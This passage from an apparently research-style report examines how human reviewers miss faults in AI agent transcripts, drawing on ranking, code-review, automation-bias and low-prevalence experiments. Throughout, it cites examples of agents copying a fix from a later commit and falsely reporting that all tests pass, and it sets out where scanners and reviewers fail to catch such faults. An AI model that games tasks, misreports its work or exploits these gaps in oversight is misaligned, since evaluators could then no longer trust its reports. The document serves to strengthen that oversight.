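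Pirolli and Card warn that analysts tend to interpret data to fit what they expect and to neglect evidence against their hypotheses. *Data Foraging*, a study of field scientists who directed a robot's data collection, similarly found that they stuck closely to their initial search strategies and adapted little to new data. Those who drew conclusions too early were more often wrong.

Software has had mixed success against confirmation bias. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reports on a method in which analysts list several hypotheses in a table, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and try to disprove them. In one experiment with a paper version, every participant showed confirmation bias, but those who used the method distorted the evidence less. The benefit was smaller for experts. When Pirolli's team compared a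 computer version with doing the method by hand, people using the computer considered no more evidence or hypotheses. A version for groups reduced bias when members began with different views, but no more than it did for people working alone. Considering alternatives seems to have mattered more than the software, so a field for rival explanations is not enough to show that a review tool reduces bias.

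### Predictions for review interfaces

**Ranking.** Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, analysed a browser that listed documents in no particular order. Relevant titles turned up at a steady rate, so users had no reason to leave a list before the end. They predicted that ordering titles by relevance would help users find relevant documents faster and shorten the time spent on each list. A better ranking of transcripts should therefore make reviewers stop higher up. They would find more faults per hour but fewer of those near the bottom, where a ranker that looks for suspicious wording would probably put the date-library run. An experiment could plant faults at known positions and compare ranked with random order. If reviewers read equally far down both lists, the prediction is wrong. Eye-tracking of web searchers offers a related test.

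Information foraging theory predicts that reviewers will choose which transcripts to open based on the snippets they see. A snippet from the agent's self-report, such as "I corrected it and all tests pass", gives no hint of copying. A snippet that shows the copied commit's date beside the bug report's date gives a strong hint, at least to a reviewer who knows why the dates matter. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same transcripts with different snippets and counting how often each group opens the faulty and the sound ones. A snippet that makes reviewers open more of both has not improved the scent, because it doesn't help them tell the two apart.

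Information foraging theory predicts that reviewers will spend less time in a transcript when they have a summary, because the summary has already given them most of the easy information. This should happen even when the summary leaves out a fault, since reviewers can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. Summaries should therefore cause reviewers to miss more of the faults they omit, especially those late in a run. Researchers could record how far reviewers scroll, with and without a summary, in transcripts whose summaries omit a planted fault.

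Comparison views, which display two runs side by side, make differences between the runs easier to notice. They should therefore help reviewers notice copying when one agent copied the fix and the other wrote its own. When both copied it, there is no difference to notice, and reviewers may pay even less attention to the steps that the view marks as identical. Testing this would require planting the same fault in one run of some pairs and in both runs of others. A view that matched a commit against the edit in the same run would not depend on the two runs being different.

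### If readers cannot tell when they have found something

All of these predictions assume that a forager notices its gains. Eliassen (2009) asks how an animal could know the average rate of gain in its habitat, or even measure its own intake when food turns up at random. A reviewer has the further difficulty that the gain itself depends on noticing, whereas an animal that eats a berry gets the calories whether or not it keeps count. A reviewer who reads step 4 of the date-library run and sees ordinary work has gained nothing.

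This objection means that experience won't bring reviewers close to the best reading time, because they could learn it only from feedback, and they get none when they miss a fault. Bryant makes a similar point about intelligence analysts, who seldom learn how good their judgements were until long afterwards. He also describes experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which people switching between tasks seemed to give each task a certain amount of time and extend it after every success. A reviewer who did this would stay longest where faults were easy to recognise. In a collection where 1% of transcripts are faulty, they would rarely find a fault and so would rarely extend their time.

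The predictions about where attention goes hold up better, since they depend only on what reviewers do notice. Suppose obvious faults take two minutes to spot on average, subtle ones take twenty, and reviewers set their pace by the obvious ones. If moving to the next transcript takes five minutes, they would read each one for 3.3 minutes and spot 81% of the obvious faults and 15% of the subtle ones. If it takes one minute, they would read for 1.7 minutes and spot 58% and 8%. Faster navigation would reduce the number of obvious faults they spot in each transcript by more than a quarter, and the number of subtle ones by nearly half.

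The predictions for ranking and for time spent reading after a summary therefore still apply to faults that look routine, and the harm may be greater than for obvious faults. The prediction for snippets holds only if the reviewer connects the cue with a fault. Comparison views depend most on the reviewer recognizing the fault. For example, a reviewer may see at once that only one agent consulted the project's history, but miss that this was a fault and conclude that the agent was more careful.

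## Experiments on ranking and reading order in search and code review

Information foraging theory predicts that reviewers reading down a ranked list will neglect items near the bottom. The closest tests come from web search and code review, where researchers have shown people the same items in different orders. If they assign the orders at random, a systematic difference in what people open or find must come from the order. The participants were web users, voters and programmers, so the results apply to AI safety evaluators only by analogy.

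### Two ways to miss a fault low in a list

A low position can make reviewers less likely to open an item, or less careful when they read it. Suppose they open 90% of the faulty transcripts at the top of a list and recognise the fault in half of those. At the bottom, they open 30% and recognise the fault in 40% of those. They then find 45% of the faults at the top and 12% at the bottom, which is 3.75 times fewer. Opening fewer transcripts accounts for a factor of 3, and reading them less carefully accounts for a factor of 1.25.

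People may miss faults in items further down a list because they never open those items or because they read them less carefully. An experiment that counts only the faults found cannot distinguish these two causes. Recording which items people open helps, but those who go far down the list may be more careful readers than those who stop early, which would hide some of the decline in care. Researchers can avoid this problem by making everyone open every item, so that any remaining effect of position comes from how people read.

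### Rankings in web search

Joachims and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search*, recorded people's eye movements on Google's results pages, including some on which the researchers had reversed the order of the results. Eye tracking can show whether someone saw a result and skipped it or never looked at it. They also compared clicks with separate judgements of relevance and concluded that clicks are informative but biased. Click counts are a poor measure of a result's relevance, but clicks are a reasonably accurate guide to which of two results people prefer. Evaluators should be similarly careful with logs from a review tool, since a transcript may be opened often just because it is near the top of the list.

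Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, tested whether order also affects what people conclude. They ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first, 102 people in San Diego spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine to research the two candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same 30 results, spread over five pages. One group's list began with results favouring Julia Gillard, another's began with results favouring Tony Abbott, and a control group's list favoured neither.

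In the two biased groups, the number of people who would vote for the candidate favoured at the top of their list rose from 31 to 46 of 68, a relative increase of 48.4%, or 22 percentage points. In an online version with 2,100 people, the relative increase was 37.1%, or about 19 points, and only 8.6% of the people in the biased groups showed any awareness of the bias. The increase was half as large among people who said they were familiar with the candidates. The Indian experiment took place during a real campaign, and the effect there was about 12%, according to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*.

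Participants clicked low results less often and spent less time on the pages behind them. The time figures do not separate the two mechanisms, because someone who never opens a page spends no time on it. Epstein and Robertson also cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks, in which the last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page. Neighbouring results probably differ little in relevance, so the page break likely causes most of that gap. If a review tool lists 50 transcripts per page, the fifty-first may be at a similar disadvantage.

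In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and the 2015 British election, and tested two warnings. Without a warning, support for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner stating that the rankings favoured one candidate reduced the increase to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result to show which candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. The banner alone did not significantly change where people clicked or how long they read, so it probably changed how much weight they gave to what they read. The labels also led people to open more of the lower results. Only lists that alternated between the candidates removed the effect completely.

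Evaluators could not copy these warnings directly. The researchers knew which candidate each page favoured, but nobody knows in advance which transcripts a ranker has wrongly placed at the bottom.

Later experiments found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied widely. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a standard ranking condition with 208 people produced an increase of 44.1%. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, the increase was 11.5% after a single search, and in a separate group it grew from 14.3% after one search to 22.6% after three. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the design to fracking and two other topics outside elections. Epstein and various collaborators ran all these experiments, so they are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent replications.

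*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* attributes the effect to people learning to trust the top of the list, because most searches are for simple facts and the correct answer usually comes first. In a supporting experiment described by Epstein (2023) in *America's Digital Shield*, biased rankings had less influence on people after researchers put the answers to simple questions at random positions. Reviewers could similarly learn to trust a transcript ranker that is usually right about obvious faults, and might then also trust it on silent faults, which it ranks badly.

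### File order in code review

Code review is a closer match to transcript review than search is. A developer submits a set of changes to one or more files, called a pull request, and colleagues check it before it becomes part of the program. Tools such as GitHub list the files alphabetically, so a file's name determines when a reviewer reaches it.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. The first and last files each contained a defect, which the researchers did not mention beforehand. They randomly assigned participants to one of two orders, which differed only in which defective file came first.

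One defect was a corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 received a discount, but the code left out level 2. The defect was found by 34 of 56 participants (61%) when the file containing it came first, and by 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. Fregnan and colleagues express this as 64% lower odds, where the odds are the chance of finding the defect divided by the chance of missing it. The chance itself fell by about 41%.

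The other defect was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK. Participants found it 52% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case took more mental effort. A reviewer had to compare the documentation with the code, and one participant who missed it admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern that some programmers look for by habit. The copying in the date-library example resembles the corner case, because the reviewer has to compare two dates. If this explanation is right, position matters most for the faults that are already hardest to see. But the experiment had only one defect of each kind, and a rough test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the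 difference between their position effects.

The first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average, and the last for 6.1 minutes. Most participants therefore probably reached the last file, and they more likely missed defects because they read less carefully. Yet after the researchers revealed the defects, 73% of participants denied that position had affected whether they found the corner case. An evaluator who wants to know whether order matters should measure its effect instead of asking reviewers.

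Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in it. The share of such files rose from 56.7% among files in first position to 61.5% among those in thirtieth. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The rise may partly reflect the size of the pull requests, since only large ones have a thirtieth file, or the type of file, since alphabetical order tends to put test files last. The measure is also very broad, counting more than half of all files as having a missed bug.

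Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%.

Many reviewers do not follow the order on the screen. Rahman and colleagues report that *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa and colleagues, 2025) studied the orders that reviewers on GitHub follow and found that 44.6% departed from alphabetical order, often by starting with the largest changes. Choosing their own order may weaken position effects in reviewers' everyday work. None of these studies compared file orders in reviews of AI-written code, where reviewers might read differently.

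### Earlier comments as reminders

Reviewers also respond to what someone else has found. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether seeing an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug helps reviewers find similar bugs and distracts them from different ones. They randomly assigned 85 developers to review code with or without such a comment. Each code change contained two bugs of one type and one of another, and the comment pointed out one of the two similar bugs.

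The pair in the first change consisted of unexpected null (empty) values passed into a function, which reviewers rarely check for, and the pair in the second consisted of corner cases, which they normally check for.

| Subject of the comment | Bug still to find | Found with comment | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Another null value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null value | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
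| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without drawing them away from others. The reminder effect is well supported, although the groups were small and the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The evidence that comments don't distract reviewers is weaker. In the first change, 67% of reviewers who saw the comment found the other bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from a 91% reduction in the odds of finding that bug to a doubling, so the experiment could have missed a serious distraction.

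This is a reason to show transcript reviewers a confirmed example of an unusual fault before they start. Someone who has just seen an agent copy a fix from a later commit has a reason to check commit dates. The example should show a fault that reviewers would not think of themselves, since the reminder about ordinary corner cases had no clear benefit.

### What carries over to transcripts

The search experiments are the better guide to ranked lists of transcripts, where the greater danger is that nobody opens the low-ranked ones, since each takes a decision and a click. Once a reader has opened a transcript, the danger is that they skim the later steps or stop before the end. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is closer to this case, although a long transcript also has steps that never appear on the screen.

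Like transcript reviewers, code reviewers read technical material and look for faults that nobody has pointed out to them. But the five files in the experiment had 44 to 63 lines each, while many transcripts run to hundreds of messages. Fregnan and colleagues expected a larger code change to produce a stronger effect. They also kept the defective files unconnected, whereas the evidence for a fault in a transcript may be spread over several steps. A reader who skimmed the early step with the bug report's date would then be unable to recognise the problem at a later step.

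Web searchers differ more from transcript reviewers, because they can stop once they have an adequate answer. A reviewer who has to count every instance of cheating must keep reading, but one who only has to establish whether a model ever cheats can stop after finding one instance, and may behave much like a searcher. The voting experiments are also relevant when reviewers form an overall opinion of a model. Two reviewers with access to the same transcripts could reach different conclusions if only one of them sees the worst runs first. This has not been tested, and reviewers who know the model well may be less easily swayed, as voters familiar with the candidates were.

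### What a random order would fix and what it would cost

Shuffling a list for each reviewer means that no type of fault always comes last. Reviewers may still read the last items less carefully. Shuffling helps most when several people review the same material in different orders.

Based on the corner-case results, if two reviewers work independently and both reach the defect last, the chance that at least one finds it is about 59%. If one reaches it first and the other last, the chance is 75%. If both used the same order, the average chance for defects in first and last place would be 72%, so using different orders adds little on average but helps considerably with defects that a fixed order would leave until last.

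A random order also makes it easier to estimate how common a fault is, because a reviewer who stops after 100 transcripts has still read a random sample. The first 100 transcripts in a ranked list would be unrepresentative.

Shuffling the whole list discards the information in the ranking. In the first section's example, a scanner flagged 30 of 1,000 transcripts, including 6 of the 10 faulty ones. A reviewer with time to open 30 would reach 6 faulty transcripts by opening the flagged ones, but only 0.3 on average from a fully shuffled list. Full shuffling is therefore a poor way to find rare faults. Shuffling only the flagged transcripts has almost no downside if reviewers will read all of them.

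Shuffling also separates related transcripts. In a survey that Rahman and colleagues describe, 66% of developers asked for files to be grouped by dependency or for a customisable order. A transcript reviewer who jumps between tasks has to recall a different set of rules each time. Evaluators can avoid most of this by shuffling the order of the tasks, and the runs within each task, while keeping each task's runs together.

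The steps in a transcript have to stay in order because each one depends on the steps before it. Evaluators could instead ask a second reviewer to start from the final edit and work backwards. In the date-library run, this reviewer would see the nine changed lines first and then look for the steps that led to them.

Rahman and colleagues recommend that code review tools show which files a reviewer has opened, marked as reviewed or left untouched, because a file with no comments may be sound or may not have been looked at. A transcript viewer could likewise record which transcripts reviewers opened and how far they scrolled. This would show which transcripts nobody had opened, but not how carefully reviewers had read the rest.

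## Experiments on machine flags and rare faults

In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, a comment about one bug helped reviewers find another like it. A scanner checks every transcript, so reviewers may also take a missing flag as a sign that a transcript has no problem. Researchers have studied this mostly in flight simulators and breast screening, where a computer marks some of the things that need attention and misses others. The participants were mainly students and people who read mammograms (breast X-rays), and none were AI safety evaluators. The experiments are a good guide to the kinds of mistakes to expect in transcript review, but not to their size.

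### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

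The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, but they did better overall than those without it.

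| What the aid did | Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid increased correct responses by about 11 where it worked and reduced them by about 6 where it failed. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, and students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

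On average, students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain these errors. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such errors in terms of attention. People check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did here. A reviewer with a long queue of flagged transcripts faces similar competition for attention.

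In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.8 of 6 to 2.6, but they still missed as many unannounced events. This makes sense, because students had no cue to check for an event that wasn't announced.

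People's accounts of how they check are also unreliable. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the reader then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues deliberately chose 60 cases in which the software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers saw them without the marks.

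| Type of case | Called back, with software | Called back, without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, no marks | 6% | 12% |

The difference was largest for cancers with no marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, but without them the gap was still large, at 33% against 54%. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or may have seen something ambiguous and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

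This is weaker evidence than the cockpit experiment because the researchers did not assign readers to the two conditions at random. The readers with software called back fewer cases of every type, including cancers that the software had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. If that reluctance explains the 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers and affected unmarked cancers equally, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points. The readers with software had also used it in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and some did not notice that it had become worse.

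In that earlier trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the software, and on average it made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data and found opposite effects for weaker and stronger readers. For the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases, the software raised the chance of catching the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered the chance of catching the harder ones by 14.5 points. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the data, and six readers is a very small sample. Still, an evaluator who tests a scanner only with average reviewers and typical faults could fail to notice if it makes the best reviewers worse at catching the hardest faults.

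### Wrong ratings from an AI system

A scanner that gives a verdict may influence reviewers more than one that only marks a passage. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

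| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones. If right suggestions improved the ratings, the figures overstate how much a wrong suggestion hurts compared with no suggestion.

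Experience gave more protection against false AI marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of nine readers looking for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false marks but only 7 with them, while very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable in both cases. Experience may not protect transcript reviewers as well, because they rarely learn which faults they missed.

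A wrong mark can interfere with both searching and judging. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark draws people to one area and away from others. In one of its experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place, though the same laboratory has not always found this effect. A flag on a harmless command early in a transcript could distract a reviewer from a copied fix later, or make the copying look minor by comparison.

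### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss rare things when no machine is involved. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage scans for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters for breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and it could matter as much for transcript review.

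In signal detection theory, people may miss more faulty items because their sensitivity has fallen, meaning they have become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. They may also miss more with the same sensitivity if their decision threshold has risen, meaning an item must seem more suspicious before they report it.

Suppose every transcript gives a reviewer some level of suspicion. The levels follow a bell curve centred on 0 for sound transcripts and another centred on 2 for faulty ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the centres, which is 2. The table shows what happens with 10 faulty transcripts among 1,000 when only the threshold changes.

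| Threshold | Faulty transcripts reported, of 10 | Sound transcripts reported, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 157 |
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 23 |
| 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reviewer has the same skill in every row. The threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

where d is sensitivity and p is prevalence. If both errors cost the same, the best threshold is 1.0 at a prevalence of 50% and 3.3 at 1%. A reviewer who just wants to be right as often as possible would therefore miss nine of the ten faults. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence goes back to 1.0. Evaluators should therefore tell reviewers how many false alarms they will accept to find one more fault.

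*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose (a very large standardised effect of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, so publication bias has probably inflated the average. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

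The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was no target, which probably taught them not to expect one. Transcript reviewers seldom get such feedback, so their thresholds may rise less, or even fall. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who classified items one at a time without feedback began to include more borderline cases as examples became rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen no cheating all day might start to count ordinary `git log` commands as cheating.

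Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for rare or common targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention rather than to thresholds. If they are right, shorter sessions may help more than telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

Thresholds also help explain the mammography results. On unmarked films, readers without software called back 46% of cancers and 12% of normal cases. If they had been just as able to tell cancers from normal cases but had raised their threshold until they called back only 6% of normal cases, as the readers with software did, they would have caught about 32% of the cancers. The readers with software caught 21%. This rough calculation pools all the readers, and it suggests that a higher threshold explains a little over half of the difference between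 46% and 21%.

A scanner also changes the prevalence of faults among the transcripts a reviewer reads. In the first section's example, 20% of the flagged transcripts are faulty, compared with 0.4% of the unflagged ones. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about AI that sorts mammograms by risk, since radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold when a list contains more cancers than usual. Reviewers who know which group they are reading may be least suspicious of the unflagged transcripts, which contain the faults the scanner missed.

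### Planted targets and other remedies

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly. This suggests that showing transcript reviewers how much they have left unread may not make them more thorough, though the record would still help whoever plans the review.

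Another approach was to ask people which item looked most like the target instead of whether a target was present. This eliminated the effect, but people named a candidate in every display, and the effect returned when they had to decide whether their candidate was really the target. An evaluator could still ask reviewers to name the most suspicious step in every transcript and have someone else compare the answers, though nobody has tested this on transcripts.

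Planting known targets works better. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead spread the planted targets through the task. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls in two blocks of 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. For about half of the students, one block also had 50 planted trials with feedback mixed in. The planted trials raised detection on the ordinary ones without increasing false alarms.

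The next experiment had two targets, T and O. When every planted target was a T, people became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. People also became somewhat better at finding a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets. In an eye-tracking version that planted one letter four times as often as the other, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked earlier at items that resembled the letter they saw most often, but they did not examine more items in displays without a target.

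For transcript review, this suggests that planting copied bug fixes would help reviewers find copied fixes, but might not help them find false progress reports. Evaluators should therefore plant several kinds of fault, including subtle ones. They also need to keep a list of the planted transcripts so they can exclude them when counting real faults. Evaluators can measure what share of the planted faults reviewers catch, but they learn little from this about kinds of fault they did not think to plant.

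Planting can also be compared with alternatives that take less effort or are more familiar. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect rare ones, though prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

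### Model-written critiques

A language model can also explain what is wrong with a passage it flags. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique text summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques also helped when human writers had made the summaries deliberately misleading. However, the models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, so a critique that mentions no problem is weak evidence that there is none.

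*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code and introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably find more. But these experiments used summaries and code, where the critic and the person could inspect the same finished product. An agent's run may look fine at the end and still contain a fault in the middle.

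A newer experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that what an AI assistant displays matters as much as how good it is. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check whether statements by AI systems were true. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For the date-library run, the equivalent would be to display the bug report's date, the commit's date and the matching lines, without a label such as "likely cheating" or "no issues found".

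### Suggested labels

Reviewers also label transcripts to check whether a scanner works. If they see the scanner's label before choosing their own, they may agree with it more often. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model made annotators more confident but not faster. The annotators often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used the resulting labels to score language models, the models appeared more accurate.

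Reviewers' deference to machine labels is a serious problem for validation. Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with a scanner on 80 of 100 transcripts. If they see the scanner's labels first and change their own to match on half of the other 20, agreement rises to 90% although the scanner has not improved. The 99% agreement that Dubois and colleagues reported for their refusal scanner is informative only if the researcher chose categories without being influenced by the scanner's. Validators should record their own label before seeing the machine's.

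Suggestions can also affect what people do about a fault they have recognised. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainee rated the image correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate. A transcript reviewer could likewise notice that an agent had copied a fix but leave it out of the report because the scanner had rated the run as low risk. This fault would be lost at the reporting stage of the first section's four-stage account, and better highlighting would not prevent that.

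### When flags help on balance

Whether flags help overall depends on how many faults the scanner catches and how strongly reviewers respond. Let r be the scanner's recall, b the rise in the chance of recognising a flagged fault, and c the fall in the chance of recognising an unflagged one. If reviewers read every transcript, the change in the share of faults they find is

r × b − (1 − r) × c

In the cockpit experiment, b was about 0.13 and c about 0.38. With those values, an aid has to announce at least 75% of events to improve overall detection, even before counting wrong instructions. The aid in the experiment announced 94%. The break-even point would change with a different aid, because people may check less as an aid becomes more reliable.

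Suppose transcript reviewers recognise 40% of faults unaided, 70% of flagged faults and 20% of unflagged ones. A scanner must then flag 40% of faults for reviewers to find as many as they would without it. If it flags 6 of 10 faults, reviewers can expect to find 5 of them instead of 4. If it flags only 1 in 10 faults of a subtler kind, such as copied fixes, they can expect to find 2.5 of every 10 instead of 4. The same scanner can improve a review overall but make it worse for subtle misalignment. Evaluators should estimate recall separately for each kind of fault, which requires sampling unflagged transcripts.

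The case for flags is much stronger when reviewers can read only a few transcripts. In the previous section's example, the flagged transcripts included 20 times as many faulty ones as a random selection of the same size. Flags barely reduce the chance of an unflagged fault being seen, because reviewers would hardly ever have opened that transcript anyway. The main risk is that someone later takes the lack of a flag as evidence that there was no fault.

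A rule from breast screening could preserve much of the benefit when people do read everything. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a mammogram before they see the software's marks, and forbids them to disregard their own findings just because the software did not mark them. It also reports a study by Freer and Ulissey in which introducing the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the share of patients called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Field studies like this can count the extra cancers, but *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that they cannot count all the cancers that readers missed.

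Telling reviewers to look for themselves first may not stop them from missing what the software leaves unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues gave their readers that instruction, and those who used the software still called back fewer patients with unmarked cancers than those who did not. A transcript viewer could enforce the order by hiding flags until the reviewer has saved a verdict. The reviewer could then add findings but would have to give a reason for deleting any. Reviewers might still read less carefully if they knew that flags were coming, so an evaluator should test this design against one with no flags.

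## Experiments that change how an agent's run is displayed

A reviewer still has a long list of steps to read even if the interface hides flags until they save a verdict. Several research teams have replaced or supplemented that list with flowcharts, checklists, extracted evidence or trees, and tested these displays with people.

These experiments come closer to transcript review than those on search results or X-rays, because most participants read records of real AI agents. But the participants were mainly technology workers, students and researchers, not safety evaluators, and in the most relevant trials they checked whether an agent had answered a question correctly. Most trials had 8 to 20 participants. Some researchers scored whether participants found errors. Others only asked them how well they understood the run, but a display can make people feel they understand a run without helping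 them find its errors.

### Errors people missed in a full log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research program in which an agent browses the web and runs code for a user. Magentic-UI lists the agent's plan, describes each action, summarises groups of actions, shows screenshots and displays a final answer when the agent finishes.

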